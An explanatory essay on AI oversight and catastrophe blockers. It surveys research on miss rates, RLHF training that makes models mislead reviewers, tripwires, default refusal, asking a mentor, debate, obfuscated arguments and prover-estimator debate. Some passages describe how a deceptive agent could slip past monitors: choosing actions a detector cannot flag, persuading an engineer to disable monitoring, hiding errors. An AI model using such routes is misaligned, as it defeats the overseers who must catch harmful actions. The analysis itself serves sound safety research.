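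Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, hoped that a system given enough varied rules as examples might infer restrictions that nobody had given it, such as not imprisoning small children. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases, then the robot breaks a blue one, and the owner keeps adding rules for more colours. Armstrong suggested that the robot could use these rules to infer a general rule against breaking vases. He left open whether this could work, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the person writing the rules.

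Language models have made Armstrong's idea more plausible. A model given a written rule against deleting cloud storage does not need a separate rule for every command that deletes it. But a general rule such as "never disable a car's brakes" specifies only which outcome is bad. The blocker will still allow the fleet update unless it can predict what the code will do in the cold.

### Why a small miss rate may not be enough

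Suppose an agent comes up with 10,000 plans for a task, and 100 of them are catastrophic. The blocker catches 99 of those and allows every harmless plan. That leaves 9,901 plans, one of which is catastrophic. If the agent picks one at random, it causes a catastrophe about 0.01% of the time. If it picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, and that is the one the blocker missed, it causes a catastrophe every time. The blocker's miss rate is 1% in both cases.

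If the agent's score is unrelated to harm, the missed plan is no more likely than any other to score highest, and the risk stays at 0.01%. But a catastrophic plan may score well because of what makes it catastrophic. For instance, a plan for running a chemical plant could save money by shutting down a cooling system that is seldom needed. In the extreme case, all 100 catastrophic plans score higher than every harmless one, so the agent causes a catastrophe if the blocker misses any of them. If the blocker has an independent 1% chance of missing each plan, the chance of a catastrophe is 63%.

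Picking the top scorer can also be fairly safe when the score is imperfect. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a score that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. On average, the chosen candidates achieved half the improvement that a perfect score would have given, but that average could still include rare disasters. The paper also cites earlier experiments with language models in which optimising harder against a learned score kept raising the score, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

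### Does the agent have to be misaligned?

Even an agent that doesn't want to harm or deceive anyone can choose a catastrophic action that the blocker misses. This could happen at the chemical plant if the agent's objective left out the risk of an explosion, or its forecast underestimated that risk, and its search was strong enough to find a plan that scored well because of the error. Some researchers would already call a flawed objective misalignment, but it is a much weaker assumption than an agent that plots against its overseer. If the objective and the forecasts were both right, the catastrophic plan would score near the bottom, and the blocker's failure to recognise it would do no harm.

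Training can produce a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined a standard method that trains language models on human approval of their answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. Nobody intended this, but training on approval rewards a wrong answer whenever the judge misses the error.

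Training can make a model's remaining errors harder to spot, even if it rewards only correct answers. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, raising its accuracy from 61% to 77%. The training eliminated 58% of its errors on questions where people readily spot a mistake, but only 36% on questions where they often miss it or need longer to find it. Ten people then judged false image descriptions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They spotted 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

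Pang and colleagues reversed this effect by changing the reward to penalise errors more heavily on questions that people found hard to check. People then spotted 77% of the remaining errors. The study was small, and the researchers ran the human test on only one model. The change also relied on reference answers to identify the model's errors during training. Developers would not have such answers for an action whose consequences nobody can work out.

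*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. It assumes that the systems are not scheming, but argues that training them on human approval would still concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to look. The systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming might put "scheming" in the test's filename, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

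A strong optimiser with a flawed objective is enough to make unrecognised catastrophes more likely than they would be by chance. An agent would seek them out only if it modelled its overseer and had a reason to get around her. Pang and colleagues found only a modest drop in detection, from 70% to 60%, but an agent actively hiding its errors could presumably cause a much larger one.

### What studies of error detection have found

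If overseers miss more as agents improve, the errors of stronger systems should be harder to catch than those of weaker ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification*, using 15 language models both to solve problems and to check solutions. One checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers to maths problems, but only 17% of a stronger model's. The comparison covered only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so both models' errors came from the same set of problems.

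Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without solving the problem, while strong models tend to make an error early and then reason consistently from it. Problem difficulty had no clear effect on how many errors the checkers caught. These findings support the sceptics' second premise, at least for AI overseers, because they suggest that errors become harder to detect as the agent becomes more capable, even on the same task.

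Most studies of human reviewers compare different tasks or errors rather than stronger and weaker agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, to write software with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Their success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers.

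The programmers were also usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. This is a problem for default refusal, where the blocker stops everything except what someone has judged safe, because these programmers would have judged most of the defective code safe. Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

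Even experts can miss many errors in their own fields. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check AI-written reports on questions from their fields, and added hidden test claims already known to be right or wrong. The specialists knew that the work included hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four fifths of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have caught between about half and three quarters of the errors.

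An overseer might miss a catastrophic action because a small error in a plan can have catastrophic consequences. A single wrong character in the fleet update, for example, could disable a thousand cars. Small errors are also harder to find than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. The AI code reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did find severe bugs more readily than minor ones, which gives some hope that catastrophic errors would be easier to spot.

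The length of an agent's record may be less of an obstacle for AI overseers than for people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave language models records of an agent's work with planted errors, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors however long the record was. However, they rejected correct work about 21 percentage points more often when the records were longer. The result does not cover concealed errors, which the paper treats as a separate question.

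None of these studies involved a catastrophe or an agent far more capable than its reviewers. They show that reviewers already miss many errors, some of them because of the ability of the system under review. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute judges that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. It also warns that these techniques depend on properties that may not last, such as models writing out their reasoning in text.

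### Where known limits protect the overseer

An overseer can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without understanding the agent's plan. Someone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses cannot lose, however intelligent the opponent is. Similarly, we know enough about atoms to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

A blocker sees the agent's action before it takes effect, so it has to predict the action's consequences but not the action itself. To predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, a person would have had to play chess at least as well as it did, but they could have known without predicting any moves that the worst result was a lost game.

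Engineers can use such limits deliberately. Suppose an agent controls a pump that delivers a drug to a patient, and the pump's reservoir never holds enough for a dangerous overdose. If the agent cannot refill the reservoir, the overseer can rule out an overdose without reading the agent's dosing plan. This is a serious objection to the second premise, because a more capable agent does not always have a catastrophic action available, let alone one that looks harmless.

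The objection holds only while the agent cannot act outside the domain that people understand. In Arbital's example, a program playing noughts and crosses turns its circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. People still fully understand the rules of the game, but the rules no longer describe what the program can do. Companies deliberately give agents access to the internet, and often to email and payment systems. An overseer can limit what an agent spends, but she has no comparable way to limit what its emails will persuade people to do.

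## Can a blocker stop actions it does not understand?

Few agents have a limit as convenient as the size of a drug pump's reservoir. Even without such a limit, a blocker might not need to understand the agent's plan. It could watch for steps that many catastrophes share, such as switching off an alarm, or it could block every action that nobody has judged safe.

### Watching for shared steps

Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers proposes a forty-page plan for reorganising patient records, and nobody on the staff can follow its reasoning. Page 31 contains a command that deletes every backup. Any technician can see what that command does, so a blocker can stop it without knowing why the agent proposed it or understanding the rest of the plan.

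This method could work because catastrophic plans often need the same few things, even when the reasoning behind them differs. An outcome that people can notice early and undo is rarely a catastrophe, so a catastrophic plan tends to involve hiding something from the people who could intervene, taking away their means of intervening, or doing permanent damage before they can react. Many such plans also require passwords, money or computers that the agent doesn't yet have.

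A blocker can check whether each proposed action turns off a log or an alarm, whether it gives the agent access to anything new, how many people or machines it affects, and whether anyone could reverse it. These checks concern the action's immediate effects, so they take much less foresight than working out where the whole plan leads.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something similar in 2014 for controlling a superintelligence, an AI system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists his proposal as "tripwiring", setting triggers that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. Claude Code's default rule against disabling logs applies the same idea to single actions.

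The method is strongest when every route to the catastrophe goes through the watched step. If money can leave a bank only through one payment system, and the blocker tracks the running total, no agent can empty the bank without proposing transfers that the blocker sees. But most shared steps are common without being necessary. If 95% of the catastrophic plans for some task involve gaining new access, a blocker that watches for new access misses the other 5%, and an agent that keeps searching after each refusal may well find one of those.

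Some of these plans work through actions that look ordinary. The bank agent that leaves a flaw in the login code gains future access through a seemingly routine edit. An agent could also email an engineer a plausible reason for switching off the monitoring. The engineer would then take the step the blocker is meant to stop, and the blocker would have only the email to check. The agent that slowly runs down a medicine stock never takes a large or irreversible step.

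Other catastrophes happen in places nobody is monitoring. The manufacturers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s did not disable alarms or gain forbidden access, and the damage occurred in the upper atmosphere. They did act on a large scale, but a limit on scale strict enough to stop them would also have stopped most other new products.

The fleet update raises the same problem. It goes to a thousand cars at once, so a rule against acting at scale would block it, along with every harmless fleet update. The company could instead require the agent to try each update on ten cars first, which would limit the damage if the brakes failed during the trial. But if the brakes failed only in cold weather, a trial in July would not reveal the fault, and the other 990 cars would get the update before winter.

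### Default refusal

A blocker that watches for shared steps allows everything else. Default refusal reverses this and stops an action unless someone has judged it safe.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. The overseer understands 900 of them and correctly judges them safe, but she doesn't understand the other 100. One of those 100 is catastrophic, and together the 100 account for 60% of the value of the agent's proposals. A blocker that stops only what she recognises as catastrophic will allow all 1,000 actions, including the catastrophic one. A blocker that by default refuses any action she doesn't understand will stop all 100, which prevents the catastrophe but loses 60% of the value.

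In this example, an action she doesn't understand is worth 13.5 times as much, on average, as one she does. The real ratio could be anything, but the actions she doesn't understand would plausibly be worth more on average. One reason to use an agent more capable than yourself is to get ideas you would not have had, and those are the ideas you are most likely to have trouble checking.

Refusing is still the right choice if the catastrophe would destroy more than the 60% that the overseer gives up. But the blocker has not told the catastrophic action apart from the other 99. Its false alarm rate is 9.9% over all the harmless actions (99 of 999), which many users might tolerate, but 100% over the harmless actions that the overseer doesn't understand.

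Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseers could approve the design and see whether it works, but they might find out through a catastrophe. Refusing every proposal they don't understand would permanently rule out a large range of things the system could do for them.

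The loss may be smaller than this, because the agent could respond to a refusal by proposing a second accelerator that is less powerful but that physicists can understand. If alternatives like this recovered half of the value lost in the earlier example, the loss from default refusal would be 30% instead of 60%.

Overseers can also narrow down what they don't understand. The Alignment Research Center describes a checker built from a weaker, trusted AI system that examines the actions a stronger one suggests. The weaker system gets more time to think, and it can run its own experiments. It can also question the stronger system about each part of the action and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It then flags any part it still doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic. With this checker, the physicists might have to refuse only one unfamiliar magnet instead of the whole accelerator.

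Both approaches give the overseer more actions that she can understand. They don't help when a valuable action has no simpler substitute and she still can't understand it after every check. Default refusal avoids the risk of such an action only by blocking it, which also loses its value.

### When refusal doesn't prevent the catastrophe

Under default refusal, the overseer only has to recognise when she doesn't understand an action, which is often easier than recognising a catastrophe. A tenth-century reader given the blueprint of an air conditioner would know at once that she didn't understand it. But a reviewer of chlorofluorocarbons in 1935 would have had no such warning, and neither does the overseer of the fleet update, because the code looks like that of every update she has approved before.

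The miss rate of default refusal is therefore the share of catastrophic actions that the overseer wrongly believes she understands and judges safe. If the catastrophic action in the example above were one of the 900 she thinks she understands, instead of one of the 100, default refusal would lose 60% of the value and still allow the catastrophe. Such mistakes are probably common, as the programmers' overconfidence in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests.

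Training could make this worse. If an agent loses reward whenever the blocker refuses an action, it learns to propose actions that the overseer thinks she understands. Some of these will only look simpler. The Alignment Research Center considers an extreme case, in which a deceptive system knows that its weaker checker cannot detect certain catastrophic actions. Flagging unfamiliar actions won't help if the system can choose a catastrophic action that looks entirely familiar.

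A blocker also needs a safe fallback when it refuses an action. The accelerator has one, because leaving it unbuilt harms nobody. But suppose an agent runs a power grid during a storm. One line has failed, and others will overload within a minute. The agent proposes forty switching operations, too many for the operators to follow in time. Either allowing or refusing the operations might black out the region. The operators have to compare the two risks, but they cannot estimate the risk of the agent's plan.

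Operators can prepare for this by letting the agent act only while a tested fallback is available, such as a simple automatic controller that can take over at any moment. The blocker then has to check that each action leaves the grid in a condition the controller can handle. This is much easier because the operators need to understand the controller and its limits, but not the agent's reasons. However, it restricts the agent to conditions that a simple controller can handle.

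### Asking for help

An agent that refuses to act whenever it is unsure will never learn to handle unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent that instead asks a mentor what to do can avoid catastrophe while needing help less and less often.

In the model, the agent faces *T* situations in sequence. In each one, it either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows it the action she would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through the whole run. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn what is safe only from the mentor.

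Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

The agent can ask less often only if it can apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation:

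|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x′*)

Here *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, *μ* is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at that step, and *L* is a constant. If the agent in situation *x* copies what the mentor did in a similar situation *x′*, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes only a little, and the change is smaller the more alike the two situations are.

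Their first theorem shows that, even with local generalisation, any agent that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

Suppose an agent makes 10 million decisions and can ask 10,000 questions. The situations fall into 100,000 kinds, each with one right action and one wrong one, and knowing the right action for one kind reveals nothing about the others. The agent can learn the right action for at most a tenth of the kinds. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 4.5 million wrong choices. Local generalisation keeps the risk that each wrong choice causes a catastrophe small, say one in 400,000 on average. But with that many wrong choices, the agent would still cause about eleven catastrophes on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is about one in 77,000.

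The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that is simple enough to learn. More precisely, her policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. (For some of these classes, the situations must also be somewhat random, and not chosen exactly by an adversary.) Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm for which both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. It works like this:

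- The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks for help at randomly chosen steps and gives more weight to the policies that agree with her answers.
- At other steps, it picks a policy according to these weights and looks up the action that the policy recommends. If the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks.

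Learning from the mentor keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the cost of each mistake.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 10% when *n* is 1 but 72% when *n* is 10. Describing the state of a power grid takes far more than ten numbers, though an agent might need less help than the proof allows.

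*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do useful work. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help or prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one try. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would, while asking for help less and less often.

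### When the mentor does not know what is safe

Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee only about as much safety as she provides. The agent's chance of getting through the run approaches at least the mentor's, whether hers is 99.9% or 60%. Plaut and colleagues accept this limit. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

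The assumption requires the mentor only to show what she would do herself, not to evaluate the agent's plans. A physicist who cannot follow the accelerator design can still act safely by building a design she knows or building nothing. The result therefore holds even if the mentor does not understand the agent's reasoning, as long as she knows one safe action in each situation.

It fails if she has no safe action to suggest, as may happen to the grid operators in the storm. It also fails if the action she would take is catastrophic. For example, a refrigeration engineer in 1935 would have told the agent to use chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

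The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. For example, two software updates might differ by only one character, which disables the brakes. An agent that measures similarity by comparing text will treat the mentor's approval of one update as approval of the other, because the two are almost identical. Local generalisation holds only under a measure that puts the updates far apart, and constructing one requires knowing which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues assume only that a suitable measure exists. They suggest that the agent could use existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but those methods would have to detect the one-character difference.

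Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to copy her without mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for an agent that only rarely asks for help, even when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is otherwise learnable.

Even with a safe mentor, the guarantee does not cover the accelerator's extra value, because it ensures only that the agent will do nearly as well as the physicist, who would never have built that design. The 2025 paper compares its result with a more ambitious one, published by Kosoy in 2019, in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible even if its mentor does not. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best action. For the accelerator, this means the physicist must have some chance of proposing the design,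 even if she cannot follow the argument for it. Kosoy's result also assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses about how the world works.

### Can any program decide what is harmful?

Default refusal and asking for help both assume that someone can judge at least some actions safe. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no computer program can make this judgement for every action of a superintelligence. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish.

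The proof starts by supposing that a perfect harm checker exists. It takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running the program will harm humans. Now pick any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
2. If *T* finishes, it carries out an action that harms humans.

The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes. We could therefore find out whether *T* finishes by running the harm checker on the new program. We could do this for any *T* and *I*, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

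Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Controlling it perfectly would then require the impossible checker. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, concludes in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that this makes a containment algorithm "unusable".

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. We can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one sentence and stops will do no harm. CSER also suggested that engineers could build an advanced AI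 system that does not run arbitrary programs. This would severely restrict a coding agent, since its job is to write and run new programs.

A catastrophe blocker can avoid the theorem without restricting the agent in this way. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" only if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A blocker that refuses by default does not have to meet the second requirement, so it can stop harmless actions too.

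Suppose the blocker runs each program in a sealed simulation for one minute and allows it only if it finishes in that time without doing harm. If *T* finishes within the minute, the blocker either detects the start of the harmful action or runs out of time before the program finishes, and it refuses the program in both cases. If *T* would take an hour or run forever, time runs out and the blocker also refuses. The blocker therefore stops every harmful program of this kind without solving the halting problem. Its only mistakes are refusals of the harmless programs, in which *T* never finishes.

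Watching for a harmful action also works here. The blocker can let the program run in the real world and intervene only if the program reaches that action, so the blocker doesn't need to predict whether it will.

The theorem does establish that if an agent can run any program, its blocker will sometimes refuse a harmless one or allow a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The reply adds that a blocker can make all its errors false alarms, but it doesn't establish that such a blocker would be useful, since one that refuses everything also meets this standard. CSER concedes a similar limit to its own argument, noting that programs can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

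Both the theorem and the reply assume that someone has already identified the harmful action. In the proof, the only uncertainty is whether the program will ever reach it. But the overseer of the fleet update doesn't know that any line in the update is harmful.

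## Can AI assistants help an overseer judge a stronger agent?

An overseer who sees nothing wrong with the fleet update might still recognise the danger if someone pointed it out. An AI assistant could read every line of the code, test it at many temperatures, and report that the brakes fail below −15 °C. Methods that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system, usually with AI help, are called scalable oversight. The help can come from a weaker model that people already trust, or from the agent itself.

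### A weaker model as the detector

The Alignment Research Center would use its weaker, trusted checker as the catastrophe detector. The checker can question the agent and run its own experiments. For the fleet update, the checker could spend a day on code that the agent wrote in a minute, ask the agent why the brake controller reads the outside temperature, and test the code at −20 °C.

The center does not yet know how to make such a detector reliable. A much more capable agent might, for example, find a catastrophic action that the detector fails to recognise. How serious this is depends on whether the detector has a small chance of noticing the action or no chance at all. The difference matters because the center wants to calculate in advance how likely the agent is to trigger the detector, since it assumes that checking every action of a finished agent would take too many resources.

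Suppose a deceptive agent would act catastrophically on one task in a thousand, and the detector flags one such action in a million. The detector would then flag one task in a billion, too rarely to show up in testing. The center hopes to estimate such probabilities instead from the structure of the agent's network. The estimate would be far lower for a harmless agent, because catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. This difference would expose the deceptive agent. But if the deceptive agent takes only catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of flagging, the estimate would be as low as for a harmless one.

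This helps a company decide whether to deploy an agent, but it does little to help a blocker. A blocker has to recognise the action in front of it, and one that recognises only one catastrophe in a million would let almost all of them through. The estimates are also not yet ready to use. When the center described the idea in 2024, experiments had not yet shown that its methods outperformed those based on importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the chance of rare events.

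The detector may also raise false alarms, since some harmless actions could confuse it as odd images confuse image classifiers. If harmless agents set it off more than once in a billion tasks, nobody could pick out the deceptive agent by its score. This is less of a problem for a blocker, which can tolerate a moderate number of false alarms.

Being able to question the agent helps an overseer less than one might expect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a person questions a single model about its own answer, the setup is what researchers call consultancy. In experiments where the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two models argued opposite sides. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An agent seeking approval for its update could do the same,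 and there would be no opposing model to point it out.

### Debating one proposed action

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models, which can be copies of the same one, debate against each other. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. An agent that acts in the world needs one debate per action.

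Take the fleet update. One model, the defender, states that the update is safe. The other, the critic, replies that at −20 °C the function that sets the brake pressure returns zero. The defender traces the function step by step and argues that it returns the right pressure, because a standard software library converts the sensor reading correctly, as the library's documentation promises. The critic answers that the cars run an older version of the library, which treats any reading below −15 °C as a broken sensor. The overseer now looks up which version the cars run. (The pattern comes from a code-review example by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.)

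The overseer settles one narrow question, and the earlier statements determine what her answer means for the update. She never reads the whole update, and she doesn't have to think of cold weather herself. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a professional's move, but if two professionals play on from it to the end, the novice can count the score.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and debate works only if this is true. They intended debate mainly for training, after which the agent could act without one. A blocker could instead hold a debate before each action takes effect. Human judges would soon run out of time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts. That model would be a learned blocker that reads the debate transcript.

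### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate could expand the range of problems a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. With evidence from a single model that the judge can check, it can settle those in NP. Each further round of argument and counterargument lets it settle problems in the next class of the hierarchy that begins with P and NP.

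Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly over a polynomial number of rounds. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, a weak judge can settle a dispute over how many primes there are below a trillion. The defender states the total and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that these add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The defender splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 40 rounds, the defender and critic disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test, whereas counting directly would have taken up to a trillion tests.

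*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human could supervise models that solve any PSPACE problem, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. Irving and colleagues offered their PSPACE result only as an analogy, because they did not expect real machine learning systems to solve every PSPACE problem.

The theorem assumes that the critic always knows which half contains the error, but the critic may have to count the primes itself to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the honest side might need exponentially many steps. They designed debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that a human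 could judge. For the fleet update, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious problem from their tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

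Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it picks one of the two ranges at random and the debate continues on that range, the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim.

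The judge can't side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who doesn't but can't point to a mistake. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot the trick in the RSA-2048 example. But for all the physics questions they had been studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

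An agent could defend the fleet update this way with 10,000 claims, each saying that the brakes work at one combination of temperature, speed and road surface. If one claim is false and the critic doesn't know which, an overseer who checks ten at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If 1,000 were false, she would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for us to search it for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument in their favour.

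### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2025 by changing the critic's job. In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims as before. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims and to combinations of them, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the overseer can judge. At each level, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

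Suppose the safety of the update rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but also states that one of the ten is false, so the update is unsafe. To win, the prover has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. If it bets that a subclaim is true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Hiding the error no longer helps the prover, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

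Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each level has a small, fixed number of subclaims, the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably improve on, using not much more computation than the prover. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

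An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. (The researchers corrected this definition in a 2026 revision, after finding an error in their original theorem.) The argument that most studies support a drug because two thirds of them do has a *ρ* of 4. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a *ρ* of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as the argument gets deeper. It is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> for an argument *d* levels deep, which at three levels is 1/256 for the first example and 1/10,000 for the second.

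If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim, even if the claim is true. This is the safe way to fail, but it resembles default refusal and has the same drawback. Software is a difficult case because one faulty part can break the whole program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive.

The guarantee also requires that the overseer's final judgement is correct, that the honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims, and that training reaches an equilibrium between the two sides. Even then, it covers only average accuracy. The prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5*ε* on questions drawn from a fixed distribution, where *ε* is a small tolerance set in advance. If *ε* is 0.001, up to 0.5% of the answers may be wrong. If one update in a thousand is catastrophic,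 the prover could be wrong about every catastrophic update and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether AI help improves people's judgement, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this in 2021. Non-experts answer questions in an expert field with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability typically lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

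In the earliest debate experiment, Irving and colleagues (2018) had two programs compete to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later results with text were mixed, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Before 2025, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see. It helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as the overseer of a blocker often would.

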